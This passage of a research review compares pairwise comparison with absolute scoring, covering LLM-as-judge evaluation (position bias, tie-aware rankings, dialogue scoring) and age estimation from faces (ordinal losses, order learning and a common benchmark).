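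Brocai and Becker then tested six real judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared by how easy they were to understand. They gave each judge every pair in both orders. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest quality gaps, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Spearman correlation with teachers' ranking |
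|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 (3B) | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

The small Gemma model changed its verdict in 78% of pairs when the two texts swapped places, always favouring the one shown first. Its ranking was still almost as good as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which changed its verdict in only 22% of pairs. Opposite verdicts on a pair count as a tie, and the remaining pairs were enough to recover much of the ranking. A developer who presents each pair in only one order would not cancel out this bias.

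The direction of a judge's position bias can also change from task to task. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent about the school texts, it favoured the first text 97% of the time, but on a second set of 200 student essays, it favoured the second text 97% of the time. A correction learned on one task could therefore worsen the bias on another.

Most of the intransitivity was harmless. True cycles made up 0.0% of the triples for every judge. In the most common pattern, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This is reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice, but the difference between A and C is not.

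Across the six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on far pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. Consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56, which wasn't statistically significant. But with only 12 data points, a real correlation of that size would often not reach significance, so overall consistency may still be somewhat informative.

The argument works best when errors on close pairs are random or when the items differ a lot. It works less well when a developer compares two good chatbots that differ in style. Suppose the chatbots are equally good, 40% of the pairs are too close to call, and the judge gives all of those to the more assertive chatbot. If the other pairs split evenly, the assertive chatbot wins 70% of the comparisons, however many the developer collects. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and when leaderboards compare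 similar models.

### Letting a scorer use comparisons

Some methods keep an absolute score but use comparisons to produce it. The judge in the method by Lawrence and colleagues first writes the worst and best replies it can to a conversation. It then fills in three intermediate ones, which gives five examples worth 1 to 5 points. To score a new reply, the judge compares it with each example, and the score is

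Σ i × [P(better than example i) − P(worse than example i)].

If a reply is clearly better than examples 1, 2 and 3, similar to example 4 and worse than example 5, it gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 − 5 = 1. Scores can range from −15 to 15.

On TopicalChat, this gave average correlations of 0.46 with Llama and 0.30 with Mistral. The probability-weighted scores in the first table reached 0.45 and 0.30 with one judgement per reply, so the five comparisons added almost nothing on dialogue. They helped more on stories, where Llama's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.43. The method also depends on reading the judge's probabilities. On summaries, its correlation was 0.37 with probabilities but only 0.09 with one verdict per example, and it took 1,000 sampled verdicts per example to come close to 0.37.

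Shi and colleagues moved the comparisons into training. Their model, SubJudge, learns from the Elo scores that a panel of LLM judges produces. It first learns to output a score rounded to a digit from 0 to 9. Then it trains on pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss, using the probability-weighted average of the digits as its score. The researchers tested it on predicting how harmful a given person would find a request to an AI assistant, on a scale from 0 to 1:

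| Training | Mean error for individual people |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Digits only | 0.196 |
| Pairs only | 0.179 |
| Digits, then pairs | 0.166 |
| Same method, with human ratings in place of the judges' | 0.164 |

The digits and pairs come from the same Elo scores, so the pairwise stage adds no new labels. It probably helps partly because it can use differences that rounding removes. But training on digits alone predicted a group's average rating better than training on pairs alone (an error of 0.234 against 0.244).

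At run time, SubJudge needs no comparisons and takes about half a second per case. For the news posts, Shi and colleagues used 600 human ratings to convert its scores to the human scale.

### Judging whole conversations

Scoring agreed with human ratings better than comparison did in an early test on complete dialogues. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, had ChatGPT judge 124 conversations from FED on nine qualities and overall, either by scoring each conversation or by choosing between two, with ties allowed. They measured agreement on 200 random pairs, using a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties.

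| Quality | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Consistency | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Understanding | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Likeability | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Flexibility | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Overall | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Scoring did better than comparison on nine of the ten measures, including four not shown here. The overall difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance with 200 pairs, but the differences for coherence, consistency and understanding are large.

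Chen and colleagues looked for the reason in a separate experiment on short stories. ChatGPT often judged both stories equally poor, and its choice between them was then unstable. Its answers when asked which story was better didn't always agree with its answers when asked which was worse. They also found that a finer scale can help. Replacing a simple scale from 0 to 100 with five described levels lowered the correlation with human ratings of the stories from 0.50 to 0.46.

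The ChatGPT version they used dates from March 2023 and is much weaker than current judges, so its trouble with choosing may not persist. But the newer results in favour of comparing don't settle whether it works better for conversations, because Kumar and colleagues used single replies to requests for advice, and Shi and colleagues used news posts.

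## Does age estimation show the same pattern?

Age estimation supports only part of the case for comparison. People can tell which of two faces is older more reliably than they can guess an age, but models trained with ordinary losses do about as well as models trained with most of the losses designed for ages. Liang and colleagues cited three age-estimation papers as evidence that plain classification and plain regression both have drawbacks. Only one of the three compares faces with each other. It does so to label photographs, and its trained model still judges one face at a time.

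### Why age became an ordinal problem

By the mid-2010s, researchers were finding fault with both standard approaches to age estimation. Classifiers ignore the order of the ages. Regression looks well suited to age, which is a number with a unit, but Niu, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Ordinal Regression with Multiple Output CNN for Age Estimation* (2016) that a regressor easily overfits because faces age differently at different stages of life. The shape of the face changes in childhood, while in adulthood it is mainly the skin that changes. They conclude that a model should also use the order of the ages, which is reliable throughout life.

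A year changes a face more at some ages than at others, even though years, unlike steps on a rating scale, are all the same length. Shin, Lee and Kim (2022) note in *Moving Window Regression* that a 5-year-old is easier to tell from a 10-year-old than a 65-year-old is from a 70-year-old.

### One face, several methods

Suppose a photograph shows a 30-year-old woman.

*DEX* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2015) keeps classification, with a probability for each age from 0 to 100, but predicts the average of these ages weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives the woman a 35% chance of being 27, 30% of being 31, 25% of being 32 and 10% of being 33, her most likely age is 27, but the weighted average is about 30. Liang and colleagues borrowed this method for their dialogue classifier.

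Niu and colleagues replace the single prediction with a series of yes-or-no questions. For ages from 16 to 77, the network decides whether the woman is older than 16, older than 17, and so on up to 76. The predicted age is 16 plus the number of yeses. Suppose she is 30, and the network answers yes up to "older than 28?", no to 29, yes to 30 and no to the rest. The answers for 29 and 30 contradict each other, but the 14 yeses still give a prediction of 30. Niu and colleagues allow such contradictions because preventing them would make training much more complicated. The order of the ages matters because predictions further from the true age get more questions wrong. For the same woman, a prediction of 35 gets five wrong and a prediction of 31 gets one.

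These questions compare the woman with a number. Zhang, Li and Loy (2017), in *Quantifying Facial Age by Posterior of Age Comparisons*, had annotators compare each face with six other faces of known age, three of them younger than a rough first estimate and three older. If the woman's age is a, the chance that an annotator judges her older than a reference face of age k is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.36(a − k))).

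This is the Bradley–Terry model with age in place of quality. Suppose the reference faces are 20, 24, 27, 33, 36 and 40 years old, and the annotators judge a woman older than the first three and younger than the last three. Multiplying the probabilities of these six judgments at each possible age gives a distribution that peaks at 30, with about an 80% chance that she is between 26 and 34. If one annotator had wrongly judged her younger than the 27-year-old, the peak would move to 26. The network then learns to predict such distributions from single photographs.

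In order learning, which Lim and colleagues introduced in 2020, the model itself compares faces. It classifies a face as older than, younger than or about the same age as each of several reference faces, then finds the age that best fits those comparisons. If the woman looks older than references aged 20 and 25, about the same age as one aged 30, and younger than those aged 35 and 40, the estimate is 30.

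Shin and colleagues replaced the three classes with a number. Their model starts from the average age of the five most similar training faces, say 26. It then compares the woman's face with two reference faces, aged 23 and 29, and outputs a position between −1 (the younger reference) and 1 (the older one). An output of 1 moves the estimate to 29. With new references aged 26 and 32, an output of 0.33 moves it to 30. With references aged 27 and 33, an output of 0 leaves it at 30, and the process stops.

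### The published gains

Each of these methods had a lower reported error than earlier methods. The table shows mean absolute errors in years. MORPH II contains about 55,000 photographs, and AFAD contains about 164,000 photographs of Asian faces.

| Method | Test photographs | Error | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEX, average age | People's guesses, averaged | 3.22 | 3.53 for regression, 3.35 for the most likely age |
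| "Older than k?" questions | MORPH II | 3.27 | 4.31 for the best regression baseline |
| "Older than k?" questions | AFAD | 3.34 | 4.13 for the best regression baseline |
| Labels from comparisons | MORPH II | 2.87 | 3.27 for the "older than k?" questions |
| Order learning | MORPH II | 2.41 | 2.68 for DEX |
| Moving window regression | MORPH II | 2.13 | 2.68 for DEX |

Most of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the method. Niu and colleagues' regression baselines used features designed by hand or extracted by a separate network, while their own network learned features and ages together. Zhang and colleagues compared their result with that of the "older than k?" questions, but they also changed the network and its pretraining. Shin and colleagues list results from another test on MORPH II, in which order learning had an error of 2.22 and moving window regression 2.00, while two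 methods that judge one face at a time had errors of 2.16 and 1.94.

There was also a theoretical argument for using the order of ages. In *Using Ranking-CNN for Age Estimation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proved that a set of yes-or-no networks is more likely to have a smaller error than a classifier with one class per age. The practical benefit depends on how well the classifier already performs.

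### Ordinal methods in 2025 and 2026

Comparing each new face with many references is slow. More recent methods mostly use comparisons during training, to arrange faces by age in the network's internal representation. Lee, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Order Learning*, pull faces of similar age together and push others apart. For face i, the loss is proportional to

−log [Σ a(i,j) × e(i,j) / Σ b(i,j) × e(i,j)],

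where the sums run over the other faces in the batch and e(i,j) is larger the closer together the network places i and j. The weight a(i,j) is 1 divided by the squared age gap (plus a small constant), and b(i,j) is the squared gap. For a 10-year-old and a 12-year-old, a is about 0.25 and b is 4. For a 10-year-old and a 30-year-old, a is 0.0025 and b is 400. Unlike a RankNet-style loss with yes-or-no labels, this loss depends heavily on the size of the gap, which makes sense when labels are in years.

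The method's error was 1.96 years on MORPH II, compared with 2.24 for a version of moving window regression and 2.08 for the best earlier method listed. Its error was the lowest or tied for lowest on five of six datasets. Several of the other methods build on models pretrained on images and text together, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the loss.

*D3O*, by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), is closer to the dialogue problem because it is designed for subjective labels. As an example, it cites a study in which three eye specialists fully agreed on the severity of a disease in only 58% of eyes. The method spreads each label over neighbouring classes instead of treating it as certain. A slowly updated copy of the model supplies these softer labels, which change during training. The researchers report clear gains over earlier methods, especially with noisy or unbalanced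 labels. The method needs no comparisons between items, so it is an alternative to pairwise training for noisy ordered labels.

### What survived a common test

Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, retrained eight methods under one protocol and found that most of the published differences between losses disappeared. They had noticed two problems with earlier results. First, researchers often changed the loss, the network and the image processing at once. Second, the MORPH dataset has several photographs of most people, and only about 10% of the papers that used it kept each person's photographs together when dividing the data. In the rest, the same person could appear in both the training and test data.

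Paplhám and Franc used a ResNet-50 network throughout and changed only its last layer and loss. They trained on six datasets, split so that no person appeared in more than one part. They ran every method from random weights, from weights pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of general photographs), and from ImageNet weights pretrained further on IMDB-WIKI (celebrity photographs with ages).

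Three of the special losses, including the "older than k?" questions, did significantly better than cross-entropy when training started from random weights, but none did after either kind of pretraining. Shin and colleagues list published errors on MORPH II of 3.27 for the "older than k?" questions and 2.16 for mean-variance loss, which trains a classifier to give a narrow range of ages around the right one. Under the common protocol with IMDB-WIKI pretraining, however, both had an error of 2.83, compared with 2.81 for cross-entropy.

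The table shows the lowest and highest error when one part of the system changes:

| What changed | AgeDB | CLAP2016 | MORPH | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.78–6.23 | 4.13–4.65 | 2.78–2.83 | 4.36–4.72 |
| Pretraining | 5.81–7.65 | 4.49–8.73 | 2.81–3.01 | 4.38–5.32 |
| Image resolution | 5.81–8.43 | 4.49–11.34 | 2.81–3.33 | 4.38–5.83 |
| Network | 5.76–9.07 | 4.06–8.55 | 2.81–4.35 | 4.23–6.88 |
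| How much of the head is visible | 5.81–6.06 | 4.49–5.06 | 2.79–2.88 | 4.38–4.63 |
| Alignment of the face | 5.84–5.93 | 4.49–4.68 | 2.78–2.81 | 4.42–4.49 |

Pretraining, resolution and the choice of network mattered much more than the loss. Paplhám and Franc also count alignment among the more important factors, but their figures don't support this. They then tried a network pretrained on 50 million face images with plain cross-entropy. The error fell to 3.38 on CLAP2016 but rose to 3.04 on MORPH, so even a large amount of pretraining doesn't help on every dataset.

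The benchmark's significance test is strict with so few datasets, so it could miss small but real differences. On CLAP2016, for instance, all six special losses beat cross-entropy after IMDB-WIKI pretraining, with errors between 4.13 and 4.28 against 4.49, although plain regression did worse. Paplhám and Franc also left out moving window regression because they tested only methods that change the last few layers or the loss, so the benchmark doesn't show whether comparing a face with references helps. *From Age Estimation to Age-Invariant Face Recognition* (Wang, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining order learning with contrastive training lowered the error on datasets other than the training one by about 1.38 years on average. Paplhám and Franc found no significant benefit from any special loss in that situation.

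### Does averaging a classifier's answers beat regression?

In the headline result of *DEX*, a classifier with averaged ages beats a regressor. In the CMADE study, the classifier used the same averaging and did worse than the regressor, at 58.1% against 64.0%. But the order in *DEX* depends on pretraining:

| Pretraining | Regression | Classifier, most likely age | Classifier, average age |
|---|---|---|---|
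| ImageNet | 5.007 | 7.216 | 6.082 |
| ImageNet and IMDB-WIKI | 3.531 | 3.349 | 3.221 |

Without IMDB-WIKI, regression was more than a year better. The benchmark by Paplhám and Franc shows the same reversal on all six datasets, although their regressor minimizes absolute error and their classifier predicts the median age instead of the average:

| Dataset | Classifier, ImageNet | Regression, ImageNet | Classifier, IMDB-WIKI too | Regression, IMDB-WIKI too |
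|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB | 7.20 | 6.54 | 5.81 | 6.23 |
| AFAD | 3.17 | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.17 |
| CACD2000 | 4.59 | 4.52 | 3.96 | 4.06 |
| CLAP2016 | 5.96 | 4.77 | 4.49 | 4.65 |
| MORPH | 2.96 | 2.74 | 2.81 | 2.83 |
| UTKFace | 4.75 | 4.53 | 4.38 | 4.72 |

A likely reason is that the pretraining on IMDB-WIKI was also classification by age, which favored the classifier. A longer paper on DEX, *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2016), supports this. After IMDB-WIKI pretraining, regression had an error of 3.650 and the averaged classifier 3.252. When the classifier was given a new last layer, as the regressor was, its error was 3.444, so about half of its advantage came from keeping the pretrained layer. Pretraining by regression would show whether the rest also came from pretraining by classification.

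BERT, the model in the CMADE study, had been pretrained on general text, without ratings, much like a network pretrained only on ImageNet. In both cases regression did better than classification, so the dialogue result is less of an exception than the main result of *DEX* suggests. The match isn't exact, because in the longer paper a classifier with ten age groups slightly beat regression even without IMDB-WIKI (5.369 against 5.586). The gap in the CMADE study was also small enough to be chance.

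### A few exact ages and many comparisons

Comparisons alone can rank faces by age but can't determine the ages. Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) show in *Regression with Comparisons* that a few exact labels can supply the scale. Their method ranks all the items, adjusts the known labels to fit the ranking, and then gives each unlabeled item the value of the nearest labeled item below it in the ranking.

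Suppose a ranking orders seven faces from youngest to oldest, and the second, fourth and sixth are known to be 25, 23 and 40. The ages 25 and 23 contradict the ranking, so the method replaces both with their average, 24. Each unlabeled face then gets the value of the nearest labeled face below it, so the third and fifth get 24 and the seventh gets 40. The first has no labeled face below it and gets a default value. For a new photograph, the method uses the value of the most similar face in the ranking.

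Xu and colleagues prove that ranking other items can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If items have eight features and the quality to predict changes smoothly with them, halving the squared error normally takes about 32 times as many labels. With a perfect ranking of enough other items, it takes about three times as many, ignoring slowly growing terms. If there are many features, a very large number of items must still be ranked. In a simulation with eight features and a perfect ranking of 1,000 items, about 50 noisy labels worked almost as well as 1,000 exact ones.

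Xu and colleagues then predicted real ages from photographs in APPA-REAL, which gives each person's true age and the average of about 38 people's guesses. They used the true ages as labels and the guesses to rank the 4,063 training faces. With fewer than 500 true ages, the method had a lower error than the nearest-neighbour methods that used labels alone, and it still had an advantage when every training face had a label. They suggest that true age is a noisy label for a face because it also reflects things a photograph doesn't show, such as lifestyle.

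This test makes comparisons look better than they might be in practice. Nobody compared two faces, and averaging 38 guesses removes most of the noise that single comparisons would have. Xu and colleagues collected real comparisons in another experiment, where crowd workers either estimated the nightly price of a rental listing or picked the more expensive of two. Workers' direct comparisons were wrong 31.3% of the time, while comparisons worked out from two price estimates were wrong 41.3% of the time. A comparison took 64 seconds on average, and a single estimate took 63. For the same total working time, combining estimates with comparisons predicted prices better than estimates alone.

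### How far does the analogy hold?

The analogy with dialogue works best for human judgements. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to guess ages, and only 43.2% of the guesses were within three years. When the same volunteers compared two faces, they were right about 85% of the time with a gap of five years and over 95% with a gap of more than ten. If we assume normally distributed errors, the standard deviation is about 5.3 years for the guesses and about 4.8 for the comparisons. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.92, and one comparison is worth more than two ratings of nearly equal items when this ratio is below 1.13. Crowd workers in the study by Shah and colleagues also made fewer errors when they compared ages than when they estimated them.

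The analogy is weaker for models. Age researchers measure success in years, but a RankNet-style score has no unit. Methods that compare faces can estimate age in years because they use reference faces of known age. Dialogues have no recorded true quality, so a developer who wants similar references has to rely on human ratings, including any noise in them.

Age labels are also much cleaner than the user ratings in the CMADE study. In some datasets, the label is the year of the photograph minus the year of birth, which is off by at most a year if both dates are right. If a pairwise loss helps mainly by coping with noise, it should help less in age estimation. Pointwise training can also average out some noise when there is enough data. In the longer DEX paper, a classifier trained on 145,275 celebrity photographs with automatic labels had an error of 4.785 years, compared with 6.521 years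 for one trained on 7,600 photographs with manually checked labels.

Researchers could also use faces to run the missing experiment on noise. They would train the same model with each loss while adding errors to the labels, then check the results against true ages.
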